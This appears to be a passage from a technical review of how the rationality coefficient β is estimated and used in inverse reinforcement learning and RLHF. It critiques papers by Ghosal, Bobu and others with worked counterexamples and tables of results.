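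Let w be the reward weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, and let τ be the temperature. The log-odds of preferring output A to output B are w·d/τ, where d describes how the two outputs' reward scores differ. The weights have a symmetric Dirichlet prior, and log τ has a Gaussian prior with mean log 2 and standard deviation 1. BPM draws 8,000 samples of w and τ with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves. It averages over τ by ignoring the sampled temperatures, and merges the experts using the mean of w. With no feedback, every expert gets equal weight.

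The authors compared this posterior mean with the maximum-likelihood estimate and the joint mode of the same model. In all three tasks, the Dirichlet density is infinite where a weight reaches zero, so maximizing over w directly would put the mode there whatever the user chose. The authors therefore defined the mode in terms of log τ and a transformed version of w. A different choice of variables can give a different mode, so their "posterior mode" is one of many possible modes.

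#### Results

The tasks were summarizing radiology reports (29 experts), captioning images (21) and writing stories (16). Language models played six or seven users per task, giving the feedback and judging the results. The table shows how often these judges preferred BPM's output, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of presentation.

| Task and number of comparisons | Against equal weights | Against maximum likelihood | Against joint mode |
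|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 100 | 91.7% | 28.4% | 28.9% |
| Summarization, 500 | 88.4% | 43.9% | 51.1% |
| Captioning, 100 | 77.1% | 44.7% | 57.9% |
| Captioning, 500 | 78.7% | 45.4% | 58.8% |
| Stories, 100 | 64.3% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Stories, 500 | 76.1% | 46.3% | 51.9% |

BPM clearly improved on equal weights, but the judges more often preferred the maximum-likelihood models in every row.

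BPM's weights were more stable across samples of a user's feedback. The authors fitted each method to three different samples and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights, so a total of 0 means identical weights and 2 means no overlap.

| Task | Comparisons | BPM | Joint mode | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 25 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Summarization | 100 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
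| Captioning | 25 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| Captioning | 100 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Stories | 25 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| Stories | 100 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

After 500 comparisons, the three methods were much closer, at 0.24, 0.23 and 0.28 for summarization. Some of BPM's stability comes from the prior, which keeps the weights nearly equal when there is little feedback. Equal weights would get the best possible score on this measure, 0, without reflecting anything about the user.

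This may also explain why judges preferred the maximum-likelihood models. The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error in w, but the judges compared outputs. If a merged model's weights must be far from equal before its output changes noticeably, an estimate that exaggerates the user's preferences could do better than an accurate one. The authors tested the opposite, moving the maximum-likelihood weights partway towards equality. At 100 comparisons, judges preferred the result to BPM 70% of the time in summarization, but only 42% in captioning and 45% in stories. The results are therefore poor evidence about which method estimates the reward best.

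#### Interval coverage

The authors also simulated users whose weights and temperature came from BPM's own prior, and checked how often 90% intervals contained the true scaled weights, w/τ:

| Intervals | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPM posterior | 88.9% | 89.2% | 0.18 and 0.19 |
| Prior only, ignoring the choices | 89.8% | 89.9% | 0.17 and 0.17 |
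| Maximum likelihood, with resampling | 53.1% | 61.6% | 11.1 and 9.0 |
| Joint mode, with resampling | 8.2% | 20.4% | 0.02 and 0.26 |

BPM's coverage is close to the target, while the intervals around the two point estimates miss the true value far too often. But a correct Bayesian calculation always has the right average coverage when the true values are drawn from its prior, so this result mainly confirms that the sampler works. Intervals from the prior alone, which use no choice data, had equally good coverage and were slightly narrower.

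Averaging over τ represents the remaining uncertainty accurately only if the prior is about right. Fitting the model with a Dirichlet prior twice as concentrated as the one that generated the users reduced coverage of w to between 71% and 77%. Even in simulations with up to 100 comparisons, the intervals for w were on average 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's.

#### What τ means when the size of the difference is gone

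Before fitting, BPM divides each pair's reward differences by the largest of them in absolute value. Differences of (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) both become (1, 0.5). Unlike the usual Boltzmann model, BPM therefore predicts the same error rate for an easy choice and a close one.

Suppose there is only one reward, and a user follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the outputs always differ by 2 units, the user picks the better one 88% of the time, and BPM's model fits τ = 0.5. If they always differ by 0.2 units, the figure is 55% and the fitted τ is 5. An equal mixture gives about 1.1. The user's β is the same throughout, so τ partly measures how similar the outputs were. It has no fixed unit of reward, and 1/τ is not the user's rationality coefficient in the usual sense. (The same is true of the coefficient in Wilcox's contextual model.)

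The division can also change the reward weights. Suppose a user cares equally about accuracy and brevity, with scaled weights of (1, 1). Some pairs differ only in accuracy, by 2 units, and the others only in brevity, by 0.5 units. The log-odds are 2 and 0.5, but every contrast has size 1 after the division. The fit is then w = (0.8, 0.2) with τ = 0.4, which makes accuracy look four times as important as brevity. BPM first standardizes each reward to the same spread, so a distortion this large is unlikely in practice. An analyst who wants to compare τ between users should still show them all the same pairs or keep the sizes of the differences in the model.

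## How have estimated coefficients behaved in inverse reinforcement learning experiments?

Choosing between a plug-in estimate and averaging matters only if a good value of β improves the learned reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does directly in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They used the strongest available anchor, a calibration task in which the researcher chooses the whole reward and tells the person what it is.

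### Fitting β on known rewards

The task takes place on a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours. A reward gives each colour a number of points, and the four numbers form a vector of length one. People give feedback in three ways. They demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or watch a robot's planned route and choose when to stop it. The Boltzmann model covers all three, with a different menu for each: the available actions, the two routes, or the possible stopping times. (The formula in the paper for demonstrations gives the entropy bonus a weight of one whatever β is. It is therefore the variant in which the form of the model also carries information about scale.)

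Estimation has two stages:

1. The person gives five responses to each of four known rewards. β is the only unknown, so maximum likelihood on these 20 responses gives an estimate β̂.
2. The person gives five responses under a reward that the learner does not know. The learner fixes β at β̂ and computes a posterior over 1,000 candidate rewards.

Using β̂ from the first stage in the second stage assumes that the person is equally careful in both and that the unknown reward is as large as the known ones. The sizes match in the simulations because every reward has length one, but they may not match for real people. For example, someone may care far more about how a robot carries their coffee than about points in a calibration game.

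Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this procedure for simplicity. They suggest that in practice one could fit β to choices made under an unknown reward by marginalizing over that reward. The fixed length would help, but it is not always enough. If two routes have the same number of steps, adding the same number of points to every colour does not change which one the person prefers. Comparisons of such routes therefore give only a lower limit on β, as in the earlier example of rewards with a fixed norm. Calibration avoids this problem because the learner knows the whole reward.

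With simulated Boltzmann-rational people, the average error in β̂ was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. Learners using the fitted β, the true β and a default of 1 were then scored by regret, which is 0 if the learned reward leads to the best possible policy and 1 if it leads to one no better than random. The fitted and true β gave almost identical results. The default did much worse when people were noisier than β = 1 implies, and about as well when they were less noisy.

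The set-up causes part of this damage. The default learner fixes both β and the size of the reward, which is the mistake described earlier. A learner that set β to 1 but let the size of the reward vary could have represented a noisy person by a small reward. Brown and Niekum's bounds failed at a coefficient of 50 under a similar restriction. These results therefore show the harm of getting the size of βθ wrong, which a learner can avoid without estimating β and θ separately.

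### Several kinds of feedback

Rescaling the reward is no longer enough to correct for misestimated coefficients when one person gives several kinds of feedback, each with a different coefficient. Shrinking the reward can offset an overestimated β for demonstrations, but it worsens the error from an underestimated β for comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a learner that picks the question expected to be most informative about the reward. In one experiment, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Assuming 1 for all three did harm mainly by leading the learner to ask the wrong questions, because it underestimated how reliable comparisons were. In another, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the learner assumed 10 for all three. It mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback, but it overestimated their reliability.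 Using the correct β therefore mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

Even if all three kinds of feedback share one β, the best kind to request depends on the value of β. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A demonstrator with a low β chooses almost at random from many options, and will often pick one that provides little information about the reward. A comparison can limit the choice to two options that help distinguish between the most likely reward functions.

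The authors also ran a user study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The learner inferred each reward using a β fitted to the responses for the other four, which gave 35 trials. The demonstrations were deliberately hard to give, because the game ran at six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour.

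| Feedback | Fitted β against a default of 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Fitted better | 0.0001 |

Participants made few mistakes in the comparisons, so the value of β had little effect there. The error bars were calculated as if the 35 trials were independent, although they come from only seven people. If the significance tests were also calculated this way, the p-values overstate the evidence. Participants were also told which reward to pursue, so the study does not test whether a calibrated β carries over to people's own preferences.

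### Why a high estimate does more harm than a low one

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring toward a low coefficient when no good estimate is available. They support this with three propositions, none of which holds exactly as stated, but the advice is sound for many purposes.

The first proposition, that the true reward maximizes the likelihood at every assumed β if the person chooses optimally, is false. Its proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which depends on the reward. Suppose the true rewards of A and B are (1, 0.9) and the person picks A. At an assumed β of 1, this choice has a probability of 52% under the true rewards and 73% under rewards of (1, 0), which therefore fit better. The proposition still fails if reward vectors must have length one, since true rewards of (0.8, 0.6) give the choice a probability of 55% and (1, 0) again gives 73%.

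According to the second proposition, the learner grows more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers only β = 0 and the limit of very large β, and the same two rewards are a counterexample. If (1, 0.9) and (1, 0) are equally likely beforehand, then after the person picks A:

| Assumed β | Probability of (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 30 | 51% |

As β increases, confidence rises and then falls, because a nearly perfect chooser would pick A under either reward. The proposition does hold for mirror-image rewards, for example when one makes A better by one unit and the other makes B better by one unit. The odds between those two rewards after a single choice are exp(β), which grows without limit.

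The third proposition is that when the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases. The proof shows only that an upper limit on the likelihood falls exponentially, and the likelihood itself can rise at first. If three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and the person picks the second, the likelihood is 33% at β = 0, 42% at β = 2 and 27% at β = 10. It falls at the stated rate only when β is large.

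For comparisons, a different argument leads to the same advice. Under a candidate reward, let d be the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Each answer adds log σ(βd) to the candidate's log-likelihood. When the assumed β is large, this term is close to zero if d is positive and close to −β|d| if d is negative. The learner therefore picks the reward that minimizes the total size of the person's apparent mistakes, and ignores how strongly the other answers support that reward. If some answers were slips, the learner distorts the reward to fit them.

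When the assumed β is small, log σ(βd) is roughly βd/2 plus a constant, where d is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected options. Each answer therefore contributes to the log-likelihood in proportion to its gap. For a linear reward with a unit-length weight vector, the best-fitting weights then point along the sum of the feature differences between chosen and rejected options. This direction is the same for any small β, and random errors in the answers partly cancel in the sum.

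A low β can still distort the estimated size of the reward. In the simulations, underestimating β barely affected regret but increased the squared error of the estimated reward. The authors attribute this to constants added to the reward, which change its values without changing the behaviour. Another likely cause is that a low β spreads the posterior over reward vectors of length one that point in many directions, so their average is short. This error matters only when the size of the reward matters, as with the toll.

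### A second test of wrong values

In August 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reported a test in which the reward could vary in size. The authors chose four values of β, ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour in gridworlds. They generated demonstrations with each value and trained learners that assumed each value, giving 16 combinations. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. The score compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly best action.

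With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a β lower than the true one. With more demonstrations, the value of β explained more of the variation in the results. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

The two studies support similar advice, but probably for different reasons. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the length of the reward, so nothing could compensate for a wrong β. The 2026 method has a Gaussian prior on the reward, and as shown earlier, lowering β has the same effect as narrowing such a prior. A low β keeps the scaled rewards closer to the prior mean, which often helps when there is only one demonstration. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a tighter prior, which an analyst could also choose directly.

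Neither of these shows whether a method separates β from the reward, and the scores in the 2011 experiments don't either. A low β is not always safe, because it can keep a learner from exploiting very reliable comparisons, as happened with the learner that chose its own questions.

### What β absorbs when the model is wrong

The simulated people described so far followed the Boltzmann model, but Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. These people chose with β = 1 but according to distorted values, so no value of β describes them exactly. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, and people with extremal bias cared mainly about the most intense moment of a route. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it.

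Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. One experiment combined the first two biases:

| Learner | Regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Assumes β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Uses the fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| Knows the biases exactly | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

The errors are too large to show a difference between the last two rows. When each bias occurred alone, knowing it exactly often gave much better results than fitting β. Fitting β also helped less with other kinds of feedback. With myopic comparisons, it helped only over a narrow range of discount factors, and with myopic stops the improvement was slight and not significant.

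Much of the benefit of fitting β seems to come from trusting the data less. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 worked almost as well as using the fitted value, while raising it to 5 did worse. The demonstrators' actual β was 1 throughout. The fitted β reflected their short-sightedness, so an analyst would be wrong to read it as a measure of carelessness. Similarly, the high temperatures estimated for some storks in TRAIL-IRL may partly reflect useful exploration.

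A coefficient that absorbs bias may also fail to carry over to a new reward. The β that would fit best with unlimited data was nearly the same for every reward when people were myopic, but varied much more when they were optimistic. For optimists, calibrating on four rewards is therefore a less reliable guide to the β for a fifth. However, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model could match the behaviour closely, yet the learner still did worse than one that knew the bias. Almost every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one.

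### Low β as a sign of a missing feature

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low fitted β as a warning that the robot's list of features may omit something a person cares about. If it does, the person's behaviour will look random under every reward the robot can represent, so the fitted β will be low.

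In the first test, twelve people gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot computed a joint posterior over 19 unit-length weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a posterior with high probability on the right weights and a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list, the posterior spread over all the weights and favoured the lowest values of β.

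Two further tests showed how the warning can fail. In one, which used a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Lowering the cup at once was optimal under the robot's formula, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the right feature was on the list. The robot identified the right weights only when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

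#### Effort as the anchor

A grid is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from a part of the cost whose weight they assume. Let f be the push, measured as a torque on each joint, and φ the features of the resulting path. The person's cost is

θ·φ + λ‖f‖²

where λ is the weight on effort. All pushes that produce the same features have the same θ·φ, so that term cancels and only effort affects the choice among them. Let f* be the gentlest push that produces those features. With a Gaussian approximation, the log-likelihood is

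−βλ(‖f‖² − ‖f*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

where k is the number of torques, seven for this arm. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖f‖² − ‖f*‖²)]

If λ = 1, a push that wastes 0.5 units of squared torque gives β̂ = 7, and one that wastes 5 units gives β̂ = 0.7. A perfectly efficient push gives an infinite estimate, as does answering every comparison correctly.

The electricity planner's payment questions worked the same way, except that a payment has a real weight. Here the researchers choose λ, and doubling λ halves β̂, so they use only relative values of β̂. In a calibration study, another 12 people each made one push to correct a particular feature. The researchers analysed the pushes with different feature lists, so the same push counted as explained under some lists and unexplained under others. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017).

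The robot uses these results to convert each new β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, then changes its weights roughly in proportion to that probability. A conventional robot with a fixed β makes the full change every time.

#### The user study

In the main study, 12 participants corrected the robot on four tasks. The cup was either too high above the table or tilted, and the robot's list of features either included the one being corrected or did not. Regret here is the difference in features between the robot's path and the ideal one.

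| Outcome | Feature on the list | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the learned weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

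These ratings fit what the method can do. When someone pushes a tilted cup upright, a low β̂ stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion about the table, but it does not teach the robot about tilt. The robot treats the push as noise even though the person has a clear preference. For collaborative tasks, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot should stop and ask whenever β is low for every set of weights. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann model.

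### Letting β vary by state

A single β averages over situations that people handle well and badly. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function β(s) that can differ between states. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(−Σ β(s) c(s))

where c(s) = θ·φ(s) is the cost of state s, β(s) = w·φ(s) uses the same features, and the sum runs over the states visited.

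One person's behaviour depends only on the products β(s)c(s), and swapping the weights w and θ leaves every product unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish the cost weights from the rationality weights. Lerner acknowledges this redundancy and assumes several people who share the same costs but have their own β(s). This helps only because both functions are linear in the features. If they could take any form, doubling the cost of one state and halving everyone's β there would leave everyone's behaviour unchanged.

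The formula also has the strange implication that people will be more willing to enter a state where β(s) is low, because β(s) multiplies the cost of being in that state. It does not predict that they will steer badly once there. To represent poor steering, β(s) would have to govern the choice of action in state s.

The evidence so far is one toy example. It used simulated behaviour with θ = (0, 1) and w = (1, 100), and recovered both from a small set of candidates. If only one person was simulated, the swapped pair would fit equally well, so the candidate set would have had to exclude it. Lerner planned experiments on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but did not run them.

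### Letting β vary by judgment

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives every comparison its own β. The values come from a language model that acts as a judge, so the method does not estimate them from the choices. The judge gives a probability D that the answer the person chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = σ(k(t − D))

The threshold t and steepness k come from a search on validation data. β is close to 1 for answers that seem sound and close to 0 for those that seem biased.

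The main experiment used about 29,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a tempting biased one. The authors constructed the preference labels so that the biased answer often won. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the correct answer:

| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
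|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without this training, the language model was correct 42.4% of the time. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, fixing the coefficient at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did as badly as fixing it at 1, as we would expect from the scale ambiguity.

The useful information came from the judge. The method improved on a fixed β by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types that it detected with less than 55% accuracy.

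This lets the judge overturn a three-to-one majority. Suppose the reward model can set the gap between two answers' rewards freely, and three out of every four labels favour the biased answer. The correct answer still gets the higher reward if the labels favouring it have a β more than three times as large as the others.

Because β depends on which answer the person picked, the formula is also no longer a model of choice. If A is better by one unit, and β is 0.9 when the person picks A but 0.1 when they pick B, the formula gives the two choices probabilities of 71% and 48%, which add up to more than 100%. β is a weight on evidence here, so it can't be estimated from choice data as a property of the person.

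### When a flexible β explains away a preference

Overruling the majority is reasonable when a question has a correct answer, as in probability problems. But many of the comparisons used to train language models concern tone, length or values, where an unusual choice may be what the person wants. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model decide which stated preferences count risks paternalism, but says it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. Its experiments did not test whether the judge leaves unusual but genuine preferences alone.

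The same objection applies to any β that can vary freely. An analyst who favours a particular reward can assign a β near zero to every choice that contradicts it. In the earlier example, weights of (1, 5) fit the driver's choices as well as (4, 3) do when each pair of routes has its own multiplier.

Repeating a question can help. A careless driver will sometimes give a different answer the second time, but a driver with a preference the model lacks will keep giving the same unexpected answer. Under the Boltzmann model, no non-negative β gives the worse of two options a probability above one half. If the driver picks the supposedly worse route in all 10 of 10 repetitions, carelessness has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 of producing that record. The analyst should then look for a missing feature or a different reward. (Repetition does not distinguish a preference from a systematic bias,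 which may be just as consistent.)

### Current practice

Fifteen years after Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis placed a prior on β, researchers still commonly take it as known. IRLEED and TRAIL-IRL are exceptions that fit coefficients to demonstrations. The main experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* give the learner the same β that generated the demonstrations (2 in gridworlds, 3 in a spacecraft-landing task and 5 in simulated highway driving). Nobody knows β for a real demonstrator, and the authors leave inferring it to future work.

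In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) learn a reward in one environment and use it to train a policy in another. They set the expert's temperature to 1 and measure the reward in the resulting units. This loses no generality as long as the user chooses the new policy's temperature in the same units. For example, a temperature of 0.5 makes the new policy twice as sensitive to the reward as the expert was. The convention would not be enough if the new environment added a cost in euros, like the toll on the scenic route.

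*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Boltzmann model. The user declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible reward, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. Like Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's ε, the limits are in units of reward, so they still depend on the reward's scale. The paper requires the rewards to sum to one. A completely flat reward can still meet this requirement, so the paper adds further rules to exclude such solutions.

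They also prove that an entropy-based estimator that sets each demonstrator's β from the declared limits can have a constant error, even on data for which the guaranteed error of their own method is arbitrarily small. The proof uses specially constructed data sets and assumes β is fixed in advance, so it does not apply to an estimator that learns β from the demonstrations.
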